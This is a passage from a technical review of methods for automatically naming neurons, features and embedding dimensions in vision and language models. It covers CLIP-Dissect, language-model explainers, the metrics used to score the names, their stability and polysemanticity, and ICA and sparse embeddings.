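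The choice of matching rule makes a large difference. Cosine similarity, a standard way to compare two lists of numbers, did poorly, probably because it gives too much weight to the many images that barely activate the neuron. The best rule in their tests has the form

score(t) = log E[p(t | B)] − λ log p(t)

where t is a word and B is the set of images that most activate the neuron. An image's membership of B is a matter of degree. The first term rewards words that fit those images, and the second penalises words that would fit almost any image. The number λ sets the size of the penalty.

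This made naming fast. CLIP-Dissect labelled all the neurons in five layers of ResNet-50 in four minutes. Its vocabulary is open in the sense that anyone can replace the word list, but it can only return words on the list. Oikarinen and Weng tested the effect of the list on the network's output units, whose correct names are the class names. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match in meaning, the average label scored 0.42 with a list of 3,000 words, 0.53 with 20,000, and 0.97 when the list consisted of the class names. The list can't be tailored this way for hidden units, because nobody knows in advance which words to include.

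The names also depend on CLIP's outputs. Bykov and colleagues object to explaining one network with another that nobody can fully explain either.

### Looking beyond the strongest activations

Network Dissection, MILAN and CLIP-Dissect focus on a unit's strongest activations. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, tested whether those activations are representative of what the unit does. They set each neuron of ResNet-50 to zero in turn and measured how much the network's accuracy and loss changed on each image in the ImageNet validation set. They then calculated how much of a neuron's total effect came from the images that activated it most.

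| Images with the highest activations | Average share of the neuron's total effect |
|---|---|
| top 0.03% (15 images, as in MILAN) | 0.3% |
| top 0.2% (100 images, as in CLIP-Dissect) | 1.5% |
| top 10% | 31% |
| top 50% | 77% |

A strongly activating image matters more than an average one, especially in later layers, but there are too few such images to account for much of the neuron's influence on the network. A name based on the top 100 images could describe those images perfectly and still leave out nearly all of that influence.

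La Rosa and colleagues had already tried to cover more of the activation range by dividing a neuron's nonzero activations into clusters, from weak to strong, and searching for a separate formula for each. They also found that moving the threshold changed which categories of label ranked highest. But with five clusters and three concepts per formula, a neuron's explanation contains 15 concepts, which Oikarinen and Weng consider too complicated to understand easily.

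Their own solution describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts. The predicted activation on an image x is

s(x) = w_1 P(c_1 | x) + w_2 P(c_2 | x) + …

where P(c | x) is the probability that concept c is present. The probabilities come either from human labels or from SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP that they calibrated to match human labels. A sparse regression over all the training images gives most concepts a weight of zero. A second step then builds a short explanation by adding one concept at a time, choosing the one that most improves the prediction. It stops at ten concepts or when another would barely help.

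For one neuron, the explanation includes 2.78 × snowmobile, 2.60 × ski and 1.97 × sled. If an image has probabilities of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2 for these concepts, the three terms contribute 2.50 + 0.26 + 0.39 = 3.15 to the predicted activation. These weights relate concepts to the neuron's activation, unlike the output weights discussed earlier, which connect the neuron to the classes.

One neuron responds most strongly to snow and skiing, and more weakly to dog-like animals. Earlier methods named it only for the snow. Across the neurons in ResNet-50's second-to-last layer, the average correlation between predicted and actual activations was 0.38 for linear explanations using SigLIP and 0.19 for CLIP-Dissect.

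Linear explanations allow more than one concept per neuron, but they assume that the concepts' effects add up. A neuron that responds to dogs only when there is snow would not fit this assumption unless "dogs in snow" were itself on the list of concepts. The method also does not account for where in the image a concept appears, which makes it less suitable for lower layers.

### Having a language model write the name

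A language model's inputs are text, and the explainer can be another language model. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL. Its three-model pipeline became the standard.

*The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) describes how Bills and colleagues used GPT-4, the *explainer*, to name the neurons of a model, the *subject*. They ran the subject on 60,000 random 64-token excerpts from its training data and recorded every neuron's activation on every token. For each neuron, they kept the five excerpts with the highest activations. The explainer then received these excerpts as a list of tokens with their activations and wrote a short description of what the neuron responds to.

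The *simulator*, also GPT-4, received only the description and some new excerpts. It predicted the neuron's activation on each token, and the description's score was the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

Suppose a neuron has activations of 0, 0, 8 and 2 on the four tokens of "she trimmed feathers neatly". The description is "feathers", so the simulator predicts 0, 0, 10 and 0. The correlation between the actual and predicted activations is 0.97, even though the description misses the activation on "neatly". A few strong activations can dominate the score, just as they dominate the examples given to the explainer. Bills and colleagues also tried putting the simulated activations into the subject model and measuring how much its output changed, but this took a lot of compute, so they mostly used the correlation.

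OpenAI reported that more than 1,000 neurons had descriptions that scored at least 0.8. The vast majority scored poorly, and most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) reported that about 1,700 descriptions, or 0.6% of the total, scored at least 0.8. They tested 300 of these on examples chosen to expose mistakes and found many errors.

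Polysemantic neurons are one reason for the low scores, since no short description covers several unrelated concepts. The pipeline also describes only what activates a neuron. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. Later layers might use it to predict that the next word begins with a capital letter, or to count sentences. "Active on full stops" would describe the neuron accurately in both cases.

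The description also depends on how the evidence is formatted for the explainer. Lee and colleagues replaced the long list of tokens and activations with the plain text of each excerpt, followed by a list of the most strongly activating tokens, which used less than half as many tokens overall. With the weaker GPT-3.5 as the explainer, the new format raised the average score from 0.17 to 0.21. With GPT-4, it made no significant difference.

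Bills and colleagues also reversed the problem and looked for directions that are easy to name. As Atkinson and Feucht (2024) explain in their class notes, *Automated Interpretability*, the procedure starts with a random direction, for which the explainer and simulator produce a description and predicted activations. It then adjusts the direction so that its activations better match the predictions, and repeats. In layer 10, the resulting directions scored an average of 0.72, compared with 0.15 for the neurons, on a test that combined strongly activating and random excerpts. Many directions are therefore much easier to describe than the neurons, as one would expect given that a language model's own axes have only a weak advantage over other directions. But because the search moves each direction towards its description, it will favour describable directions whether or not the model uses them.

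### Methods since 2025

*Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) surveys later work. Researchers have largely moved from fixed lists to descriptions that a language model writes freely. They have also often moved from neurons to the features of sparse autoencoders, models that rewrite a representation as a few active features out of a large learned set. Of the 16 studies the survey compares, ten describe such features and four describe neurons, with two counted in both groups. The naming procedure is still mostly that of Bills and colleagues, with newer language models writing the descriptions.

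In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) give each unit of an image model a vector before naming it. To compute this vector, SemanticLens selects the images that most activate the unit and crops each one to the part responsible for the activation. It then converts the crops into vectors with CLIP or a similar model and averages them. About 30 images were enough for a stable average on ImageNet.

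To label a unit, SemanticLens compares its average vector with the vectors for a preset list of concepts, after subtracting the similarity to an empty text template. The unit gets the closest label, or no label if none is similar enough. Even without labels, a person can type in a concept and find the units closest to it, or check which concepts two networks have in common. The system also records how relevant each unit is to individual predictions, so an auditor can look up what a unit responds to and which predictions it matters for.

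SemanticLens still relies on the strongest activations being representative, and its averaging creates a further problem for polysemantic units. Suppose half of a unit's crops show feathers and half show bicycle spokes, and the two sets have vectors of equal length at right angles. The average has a cosine similarity of 0.71 to each, so both labels fit only moderately well, and a concept between them could fit better than either. Dreyer and colleagues therefore provide a separate measure of how polysemantic a unit is.

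*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) removes both the preset list and the dependence on existing images. It keeps a scored list of candidate names for a neuron, starting with five ImageNet classes that activate the neuron strongly and five random ones. A language model reads the list and proposes a new concept. An image generator makes five pictures of that concept, and the neuron's average activation on them becomes the concept's score. After ten rounds, the language model proposes a more general concept based on the top three, and this concept is scored the same way. The neuron is given the name with the highest score.

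For example, if "strawberry" and "cherry" both score well, the language model might propose "red fruit". One neuron was initially labeled "pool table", but it responded more strongly to weightlifting, and the last step produced the broader concept of physical exercise. Zaigrajew and colleagues report that, on average, 25% of the concepts they found were missing from predefined vocabularies.

According to Atkinson and Feucht, an earlier system, MAIA, let a language model design its own experiments by generating images, editing them and observing how the neuron responded. LINE instead follows a fixed loop, which makes it easier to see where a name came from. Both can test a hypothesis on new images, whereas CLIP-Dissect and SemanticLens use only what is already in the dataset.

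LINE's names do well on *CoSy*, a benchmark that generates images from a name and checks whether they activate the neuron more than control images do. On ResNet-50, they had an average AUC of 0.97, compared with 0.88 for INVERT and 0.87 for CLIP-Dissect. But this test is close to what LINE optimises, which is how strongly a name's generated images activate the neuron. Another test measured the correlation between a neuron's activations on images and how closely each image matched the name. LINE still beat both methods, but its average correlation was only 0.08. Images generated from a name can therefore activate a neuron strongly even when the name is a poor predictor of the neuron's activation on other images.

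Most methods for language models still give each unit a single description, according to Feldhus and Kopf. PRISM, a 2025 framework, allows several. Feldhus and Kopf also point out that descriptions change with the prompt and the choice of explainer, and are often too broad. It is not yet known whether explainers are biased toward simple concepts, such as the names of cities, over relations such as subject-verb agreement. If they are, they could name a neuron that tracks grammar after whatever nouns appeared in its examples.

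## How accurate are the names?

A correctly named unit should be active when the concept is present and inactive when it is absent, including on inputs that were not used to choose the name.

Suppose a unit is active on 50 of 1,000 photographs, and three methods name it "animal", "parrot" and "bird". With invented numbers, the photographs divide as follows:

| Name | Active, concept present | Active, concept absent | Inactive, concept present | Inactive, concept absent |
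|---|---|---|---|---|
| animal | 48 | 2 | 352 | 598 |
| parrot | 10 | 40 | 0 | 950 |
| bird | 45 | 5 | 7 | 943 |

"Animal" fits 96% of the photographs that activate the unit, but only 12% of animal photographs activate it. "Parrot" fits only 20% of the photographs that activate the unit, though every parrot photograph activates it. "Bird" does well on both measures, with 90% and 87%.

Oikarinen and colleagues treat a unit's name as a prediction of the unit's activation. They therefore define *recall* as the share of activating inputs that contain the concept, and *precision* as the share of inputs containing the concept that activate the unit. Papers that treat the unit as a detector of the concept swap the two definitions.

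Most human studies measure only recall, because raters see the inputs that activate a unit most and judge whether the name fits them. Such raters would accept "animal" as a name for this unit. Accuracy, the share of photographs on which the name and the unit agree, is also misleading. "Parrot" has an accuracy of 96%, but a name for something that appears in none of the photographs would have 95%, since the unit is inactive on 950 of them. Intersection over union (IoU) ranks the names sensibly, with 0.12 for "animal", 0.20 for "parrot" and 0.79 for "bird".

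### Testing the scores

Oikarinen and colleagues fitted the evaluations from 19 studies into one framework. Each evaluation compares a list of the unit's activations with a list that records whether the concept is present in each input. The second list may come from people, labelled data or another model. They then ran two sanity checks on 18 metrics for comparing the lists, starting from the correct concept for each unit:

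- The *missing labels test* deletes a random half of the concept's positive labels, which imitates a name that is too narrow.
- The *extra labels test* adds positive labels to random inputs until there are twice as many, which imitates a name that is too broad.

A good metric should score the altered labels lower than the original ones. A metric passed if its score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by more than 0.001 for over 90% of units in both tests. This had to hold for real units from image and language models, and for simulated units that matched their concept perfectly. The table gives the share of real units for which the score fell.

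| Metric | Where it is used | Missing labels | Extra labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | ratings of the top inputs | 99% | 0% | fails |
| Precision | some tests with generated images | 46% | 100% | fails |
| Accuracy | some models with built-in concepts | 24% | 70% | fails |
| AUC | INVERT, *CoSy* | 53% | 100% | fails |
| Correlation, half top and half random inputs | Bills and colleagues | 88% | 60% | fails |
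| IoU | *Network Dissection* | 94% | 100% | passes |
| Correlation, all inputs | linear explanations | 99% | 100% | passes |

The only other metrics that passed were cosine similarity, the area under the precision-recall curve, and the F1-score, which combines precision and recall and always ranks names in the same order as IoU.

Most of the failures occur because concepts are rare. Suppose a unit is active on exactly the 10 images out of 10,000 that contain its concept, so its AUC and IoU are both 1. After the test deletes five of the ten labels, the IoU drops to 0.5. The AUC drops only to 0.99975, because the five images that lost their labels are a tiny fraction of the 9,995 now counted as lacking the concept. For concepts present in more than 10% of inputs, every metric except recall passed the extra labels test on the simulated units.

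Evaluations that generate images from a name have a related problem. They count every control image as lacking the concept, although some may contain it. Because their labels are incomplete, they have to use metrics that tolerate missing labels, and those metrics do not penalise names that are too narrow. This may partly explain why LINE's names did so much better on *CoSy* than at predicting activations on other images.

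Bills and colleagues' scoring overrepresents the strongest activations, which makes it behave more like recall. Oikarinen and colleagues think this explains why Huang and colleagues found so many errors in descriptions that had scored at least 0.8. Newer tests can be lenient in the same way. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026), a language model matched a feature's top text snippets to the correct one of ten descriptions 80% of the time (chance is 10%). The nine wrong descriptions belonged to other features, so a description could be much too broad and still be the best of the ten.

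Oikarinen and colleagues also tested the metrics on units whose concepts they already knew, such as a classifier's output units. They measured how consistently each metric scored correct names above incorrect ones, where 1 is perfect. Correlation did best at 0.88, compared with 0.67 for recall and 0.66 for correlation computed on half top-activating and half random inputs. Hidden units may behave differently, and their correct names are not known. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) notes that comparisons with class labels cannot assess names even in the layer just before the output. Passing the sanity checks is only a minimum requirement for a metric.

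### How well do current methods score?

*Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reports the first crowdsourced study to measure correlation across all inputs. Paying three people to check one name against every image in the ImageNet validation set would cost about $600. The researchers instead showed raters 90 images per name, favouring those likely to affect the correlation most, and corrected for the uneven sampling. This reduced the cost to $0.72 per name.

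Researchers compared five methods on the same 200 neurons, 100 in ResNet-50 and 100 in a vision transformer, allowing one concept per name. The average correlations were 0.19 for linear explanations, 0.16 for CLIP-Dissect, and 0.12 each for INVERT, MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect. MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect use large language models to write the neurons' names.

A correlation of 0.19 means the name accounts for less than 4% of the variation in the neuron's activation. The correlations are low partly because the raters were wrong about 13% of the time and because a single yes-or-no concept cannot capture how strongly a neuron responds. Even when a model replaced the raters, the best single-concept names reached correlations of only 0.24 on ResNet-50 and 0.30 on the transformer.

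The study used SigLIP, an image-text model, to help interpret the human ratings. The winning method, linear explanations, also uses SigLIP, so this could have favoured it. However, the method still came first when the researchers interpreted the ratings without SigLIP's predictions. They think it won because it is the only method that fits the whole range of activations, while the others rely mainly on the strongest ones and produce names that are too specific.

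### Will a name hold on new data?

Training a classifier means searching for a network that matches human labels. Choosing a name is like doing this in reverse, because we search for a human concept that matches a unit. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) uses this similarity to adapt the theory of how well classifiers generalise.

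They assume a finite list of C concepts and n test images drawn independently from the population of interest. With probability at least 1 − δ, every concept's measured score is then within r of its true score. For accuracy,

r = √( ln(2C/δ) / 2n )

The name with the highest measured score is therefore at most 2r worse than the best name on the list. With 50,000 images, 20,000 candidate words and 95% confidence, r is 0.012, so the chosen name is within about 0.023 of the best.

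Accuracy, however, fails both sanity checks, so the metric that is easiest to estimate can be a poor measure of whether a name is right. For IoU, n counts only the images in which the unit is active, the concept is present, or both. If there are only 500 such images, the margin r rises to 0.12. *Network Dissection* accepts names with an IoU just above 0.04, and a margin of 0.12 is too wide to tell such a name from a useless one. In simulations with a concept present in one image in 1,000, accuracy again needed the fewest images for a reliable estimate, and AUC needed far more than IoU did.

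The theorem also guarantees only that the method will pick one of the best-fitting words on the list, so if every word there fits poorly, the chosen name will too.

Yan and colleagues measure stability separately, by *bootstrapping*. They draw images at random from the test set, with replacement, to make a new set of the same size, then name the unit using that set. They do this 100 times and count the names. The table shows how often the most common name came up, on average, in ResNet-50, a vision transformer (ViT-B/16) and a newer convolutional network (ConvNeXt).

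| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | 67% | 51% | 54% |
| *Network Dissection* | 79% | 91% | 28% |

Neither method produces reliably stable names, and *Network Dissection* produces both the most and the least stable ones, depending on the network. Some of the changes may be harmless. As the number of images grew from 100 to 50,000, CLIP-Dissect's names for one neuron included "python" and "reptiles", which could describe the same neuron at different levels of detail, but also "sculpture", which could not.

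Yan and colleagues suggest reporting a set of names rather than one, adding the most common names until they account for 95 of the 100 runs. They prove a lower bound on the probability that this set includes the right name, assuming that the right name is on the list and its true score is higher than every other name's by some margin. The bound is over 99% if a single run errs 1% of the time, but only 44% if it errs 5% of the time. The calculation also treats the runs as independent, although they all reuse the same images.

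A stable name is not necessarily correct, since a method could produce the same wrong name every time. Resampling one dataset also does not show what the results would be on a different dataset.

### Names that change with the dataset

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, compared the sentences that most activated neurons in the language model BERT across several text datasets. A neuron's top sentences might share an obvious theme in one dataset and a different theme in another. The neuron encoded something far more complex than either theme suggested. Directions that combined several neurons gave the same illusion of encoding one simple concept.

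The researchers attribute this partly to the geometry of BERT's representations and partly to the datasets, each of which covers only a narrow range of sentences. Suppose a neuron's activation is 9 on song lyrics, 7 on recipes and 5 on legal notices. In a collection with no lyrics, the sentences that activate it most would all be recipes. In a collection of court records, they would all be legal notices, so someone who saw only one of these collections would confidently give the neuron the wrong name.

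Oikarinen and colleagues add that looking only at the top inputs contributes to the illusion. A dimension might respond to recipes, legal notices and lyrics, when the collection contains only the first two. A score that covers all activations would show that the name "recipes" is incomplete, but no score computed on that collection could detect the response to lyrics. Yan and colleagues' guarantee does not solve this problem, because it assumes that the test inputs come from the same population as the inputs the name is supposed to describe.

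### Units with several meanings

A single name will also fail if a unit responds to several unrelated things. PRISM, which allows several descriptions per unit, takes 1,000 text excerpts from the top 1% of a unit's activations and sorts them into five clusters by meaning. A language model then describes each cluster. In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues tested each description by having a language model write ten texts about it. They then measured whether these texts activated the unit more strongly than 1,000 random texts did. The scores are AUCs, so 0.5 is chance.

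| Model and type of unit | Best existing single description | PRISM, average of five | PRISM, best of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, neurons | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, neurons | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| GPT-2 Small, sparse autoencoder features | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 2, sparse autoencoder features | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.54 |

The best-of-five column favors PRISM because PRISM gets five attempts and the other methods get one. With only ten texts per description, the best of five descriptions unrelated to a neuron would score about 0.61 by chance. The result for GPT-2 XL is far above that, so at least one of the five descriptions usually captures something real about the neuron. But the average description is no better than the existing single one, and someone reading all five would not know which to trust.

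PRISM always produces five descriptions, even for a unit with one meaning. Kopf and colleagues estimate how polysemantic a unit is by measuring how similar its five descriptions are, with low values meaning diverse meanings. In a small study with seven participants and eight units, human ratings broadly agreed with this measure. For example, an annotator gave one neuron in GPT-2 XL a score of 0.40, and PRISM gave it 0.38.

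PRISM builds its clusters only from the top 1% of activations, so it can miss a meaning that activates the unit more weakly. Description quality also fell when the researchers tested activations from lower in the range.

### Units that respond to something missing

A unit may become more active because a concept is absent. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, say that a neuron encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to an input lowers the neuron's activation. This requires only a negative weight from an earlier neuron that detects the concept, and something else that activates the neuron. For example, a neuron with weights of 1 on "dog" and −1 on "long snout" would respond to dogs without long snouts.

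If dogs activate a neuron and snouts suppress it, the images that activate it most will show dogs without visible snouts. A method that looks for what those images have in common will find "dog" and miss the effect of snouts. A ReLU makes this effect even harder to detect, because after it a suppressed neuron has the same output as one that had nothing to respond to.

To test real networks, Hesse and colleagues took the 100 images that most activated each unit in the last layer before the classifier. They pasted a small patch into a random corner of each image and measured the average activation again. The patches were either random or taken from the image regions that activated the unit least.

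| Network | Activation without a patch | With a random patch | With a least activating patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 0.94 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.24 |

In the two convolutional networks, VGG19 and ResNet-50, the least activating patches removed most of the activation, and random patches removed little. The effect was less clear in the vision transformer, where random patches caused 40% of the drop. The experiment shows that some image patterns suppress these units, but the patterns need not be concepts that people can name. In the examples the researchers examined, the suppressing patterns often came from a similar class. For instance, features of border collies activated one channel important for recognising that breed, and features of Leonbergers, another dog breed, suppressed it.

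Mu and Andreas's formulas can include NOT, as in "(water OR river) AND NOT blue", but NOT means only that the unit's active regions do not overlap with blue ones. When Hesse and colleagues pasted in patches of the concepts that followed NOT, activations fell no more than they did with random patches.

A network can use the absence of a feature as evidence, and overlooking this can leave errors uncorrected. Hesse and colleagues trained a classifier on images of skin lesions in which every benign example had a coloured patch beside the lesion. A standard correction discouraged the network from using the patch as evidence that a lesion was benign. But the network still treated the lack of a patch as evidence of malignancy, and it recognised only 17% of malignant lesions with patches. Discouraging both shortcuts raised this to 43%.

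### Is the name at fault, or the unit?

A low score may mean that a unit is meaningless or that the naming method missed a better name. To tell which, researchers can name the same units with a different method and compare the scores.

Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, did this for language models. FADE uses a language model as a judge and scores a description in several ways, including:

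- *Clarity*: whether texts written to fit the description activate the unit more than ordinary texts do.
- *Responsiveness*: whether ordinary texts that contain the concept activate the unit more than those that don't.
- *Purity*: whether the texts that activate the unit most strongly all contain the concept.

Another score measures whether changing the unit affects the model's output as the description predicts. Huang and colleagues also tested this.

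Puri and colleagues had different language models describe the same features, using the same procedure:

| Model that wrote the descriptions | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.73 |

Since the features were the same in every row, the differences must come from the descriptions. The judge was GPT-4o mini, which might be biased towards a related model's wording, but the 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored almost as well as GPT-4o. Changing the prompt and how the text was prepared also helped. For one set of sparse autoencoder features, clarity rose from 0.43 for the published descriptions to 0.57 for the researchers' own.

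The pattern of scores can also indicate what went wrong. One feature responds to the expression "under someone's belt", but its description was just "belt". Its responsiveness and purity were high because the ordinary texts that activated it did contain the word, but its clarity was low because newly written texts about belts did not activate it. A more precise description would solve this problem. Low purity suggests that the unit also responds to other things, which no description of a single concept can fix.

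Allowing longer names can also improve accuracy, even when the method stays the same. In Oikarinen and colleagues' comparison of neurons in image models, linear explanations built from dataset labels had an average correlation of 0.18 on ResNet-50 with one concept per neuron and 0.29 with about four. On the vision transformer, the correlation rose from 0.27 with one concept to 0.32 with about two. A longer explanation can always fit somewhat better, but the large gain on ResNet-50 suggests that many of its neurons do not correspond to a single concept on the list and need more than one name.

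Comparing layers gives similar evidence. Puri and colleagues used the same procedure to describe neurons in two layers of the language model Gemma 2, and the descriptions scored 0.67 for clarity in layer 20 but 0.44 in layer 12. They had tuned the procedure on layer 20, which favored that layer, but they also inspected 50 units from layer 12 by hand and found them highly polysemantic.

Oikarinen and colleagues point out that some units respond to specific graphical patterns that are hard to put into words. Even if such a unit responded to the same pattern in every dataset and the naming method worked well, every available name would still score badly.

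## Can the dimensions of word and text embeddings be named?

An *embedding* is a vector that represents a word or a longer text. Search engines and other programs usually compare embeddings by their dot product or the angle between them to judge how close two texts are in meaning.

Every dimension of the earliest word vectors had a name. Herasimchyk, Abdelhalim and colleagues (2025) explain in *Prediction is not Explanation* that the models behind these vectors derived a word's meaning from how often it occurred near other words, and that each dimension stood for one of those other words. If "dog" occurs 40 times near "bark" and twice near "engine", its count vector has a 40 in the "bark" dimension and a 2 in the "engine" dimension. Later models such as Word2Vec and GloVe condensed this information into far fewer dimensions, which no longer stand for particular words.

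Rotating all the vectors in an embedding together doesn't change any of their dot products, so an embedding used only through dot products has no fixed axes to name. To fix the axes, researchers have used the statistics of the finished embedding, constraints during training, and lists of meanings chosen in advance.

### Rotating a finished embedding

*Independent component analysis* (ICA) began as a way to separate mixed signals, such as the voices of several people speaking at once. Applied to embeddings, it first removes the correlations between dimensions and gives each a variance of 1. Any rotation of the result keeps both properties, so ICA needs another criterion to choose the axes. It chooses the rotation whose coordinates are distributed least like a bell curve.

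This works because a mixture of independent quantities looks more like a bell curve than the quantities themselves do. If two independent properties each occur in 10% of words, each property has a kurtosis of 8.1, an equal mixture of the two has 5.6, and a bell curve has 3. Rotating the axes so that the values along them look least like a bell curve therefore separates the two properties.

Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023) applied ICA to 300-dimensional word embeddings in *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, and named each component after its highest-scoring word. The top words on one component included "cars", "car" and "ferrari", so its name is [cars]. "Ferrari" also scores high on [italian], and "kurosawa" scores high on [film] and [japanese].

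To test whether the result depends on the original coordinates, they also used matched components to translate English words into five other languages. ICA found the right translation for 19% of words with one set of embeddings and 43% with another. Randomly rotating and rescaling the embeddings beforehand changed these figures by less than one percentage point.

In *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings*, Musil and Mareček (2022) measured how coherent a component's top words are. They showed people four words from one end of a component and an intruder word from another component. People spotted the intruder 42% of the time for ICA components and 31% for the original Word2Vec dimensions, where guessing would give 20%. Each component has two ends, and usually only one is meaningful. If people always spot the intruder at a meaningful end and guess at the others,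 a little over half of the ICA components have a meaningful end, compared with just over a quarter of the original dimensions.

Some of the remaining components are probably noise, and ICA gives slightly different components on each run. One coherent component grouped the surnames of famous people called David, which reflects the news articles in the training text more than any general feature of language. Components can also combine sensibly. The words with the highest product of a "sound" component and an "animals" component included "growl", "barking" and "purr". *Understanding Higher-Order Correlations Among Semantic Components in Embeddings* (2024) points out that the components are not fully independent, despite the method's name.

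Liu and Han (2026), in *ICA Lens*, applied ICA to the token embeddings and residual streams of three language models. Of 150 randomly chosen components, 127 received names in which the annotators had high confidence. A second expert then wrote prompts that should or should not activate each of the 127, and found full support for 121 names and partial support for the other six. One component, for example, scored −22.4 on "after" in "I went outside to play after I finished my homework", but only −1.0 on "when" in the same position. (The sign is arbitrary.)

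These prompts are a useful check, but they don't measure how well a name predicts the component's activation on ordinary text. The expert rated the name "scientific research, citation" 9 out of 10, but revised it to refer only to the full stop after the title in a scientific reference. Someone relying on the original name would expect the component to respond to far more than it does.

The names can still show that an embedding contains more than a word's meaning. In the token embeddings of Qwen 3.5, "king" and "queen" share a component named "royal". "Queen" also scores high on "woman, female" and "letter Q", while "king" scores high on "letter K". The two embeddings therefore reflect a difference in spelling as well as gender.

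In *Structure Retention in Embedding Spaces as a Predictor of Benchmark Performance*, Myntti, Kanerva and colleagues (2026) fitted ICA to embeddings of whole English texts and their French translations to look for a component that tracks language. In one embedding model, a single component differed much more between translations than the others did, but in another model no component stood out. Unlike sparse autoencoders, ICA cannot return more components than the embedding has dimensions, so it cannot fully undo superposition.

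### Learning sparse, non-negative dimensions

Another approach is to learn the embedding under constraints that a rotation would violate. Zheng, Baker and colleagues (2019) did this with SPoSE (Sparse Positive Similarity Embedding) in *Revealing Interpretable Object Representations from Human Behavior*. They showed online workers photographs of three objects and asked which was the odd one out, collecting 1.45 million judgements covering 1,854 kinds of object.

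SPoSE gives each object a vector x with no negative entries. The probability that a person groups objects i and j, leaving out the third, is

P(i, j) = exp(x_i · x_j) / (sum of the same expression over all three pairs)

Suppose a model has two dimensions, "food" and "red", and the vectors are (1, 1) for a tomato, (1.5, 0) for milk and (0, 1) for lipstick. The dot products are 1.5 for tomato and milk, 1 for tomato and lipstick, and 0 for milk and lipstick. The model predicts that 55% of people will group the tomato with the milk, 33% the tomato with the lipstick, and 12% the milk with the lipstick. Turning the axes slightly in either direction would give milk or lipstick a negative coordinate, and the model's coordinates cannot be negative.

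Training finds vectors that make the recorded choices likely, while a penalty on the sum of all coordinates pushes most of them towards zero. Zheng and colleagues started with 90 dimensions and kept 49 after discarding those that had shrunk to almost nothing. The median object had nonzero values on 14 dimensions. The model predicted 63.7% of choices on new triplets, close to 67.3%, the most any model could achieve given how often people disagree. When the researchers trained it 11 more times, about 39 dimensions matched closely between any two runs.

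The researchers named the dimensions by looking at the highest-scoring objects and checking which features from an existing list of 5,929, such as "is red" or "made of metal", best predicted each dimension. Some dimensions tracked categories such as animals, and others tracked materials or colours. The median correlation between a dimension and its prediction was 0.58, so the listed features explain only about a third of the variation in a typical dimension. The dimensions describe how people group pictures of objects, and a language model may represent the corresponding words differently.

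Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), two of whom had worked on SPoSE, extended the approach to other data in *Similarity-Based Representation Factorization for Revealing Interpretable Dimensions in Representational Data*. Their method starts with a table S of similarities between items and looks for a matrix W with no negative entries such that

S ≈ WW^T

Each row of W is an item's new vector. If the similarities come from dot products or distances between embeddings, rotating those embeddings leaves S unchanged, so the new dimensions cannot depend on the old axes. The method chooses the number of dimensions by hiding some of the similarities and finding which number predicts them best. This gave between 2 and 268 dimensions on datasets that included human judgements, brain recordings and an image network.

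In a dataset of the words people think of when they see a cue word, the method found dimensions for food, alcoholic drinks, physical strength and affection. But Mahner and colleagues warn that using too many dimensions can produce some that fit noise and still look coherent. So a convincing list of top words is not enough to show that a dimension is real.

### Defining the dimensions in advance

Researchers can name the dimensions in advance by writing a list of yes-or-no questions and using each answer as a dimension. Suppose the questions are whether a text concerns health, whether it concerns politics, and whether it reports on research. A text about a study of exercise and health has the embedding (1, 0, 1).

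In *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions*, Oda, Chuang and colleagues (2026) generated the questions automatically. They sorted about 6.8 million texts into 40 clusters, then repeatedly split each cluster into five. For each cluster, a language model wrote ten questions whose answer should be "yes" for texts inside the cluster and "no" for those outside it. After removing near-duplicates, they had 213 broad questions at the first level and 13,914 specific ones at the fourth.

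Asking a language model thousands of questions about every text would take a lot of computation, so a small network for each question learns to predict the language model's answer. These networks take a conventional embedding as input, so the named dimensions are still computed from unnamed ones.

The table compares the results with those of AnglE (a conventional embedding model) and BM25 (a standard formula that ranks documents by the words they share with a query). Higher scores are better.

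| Method | Questions | Similarity | Clustering | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 213 | 66.9 | 26.3 | 6.4 |
| Level 2 | 861 | 74.3 | 32.6 | 16.7 |
| Level 3 | 3,462 | 78.8 | 36.9 | 27.3 |
| Level 4 | 13,914 | 79.3 | 38.0 | 31.6 |
| AnglE | none | 85.9 | 42.1 | 56.2 |
| BM25 | none | – | – | 43.2 |

Even with nearly 14,000 questions, the embeddings score about 7 points lower than AnglE on judging similarity and 25 points lower on retrieval. A search query often depends on a particular name or number that none of the prepared questions covers. BM25, which matches words much as the early count vectors did, is also easy to interpret and retrieves documents better than the embeddings do.

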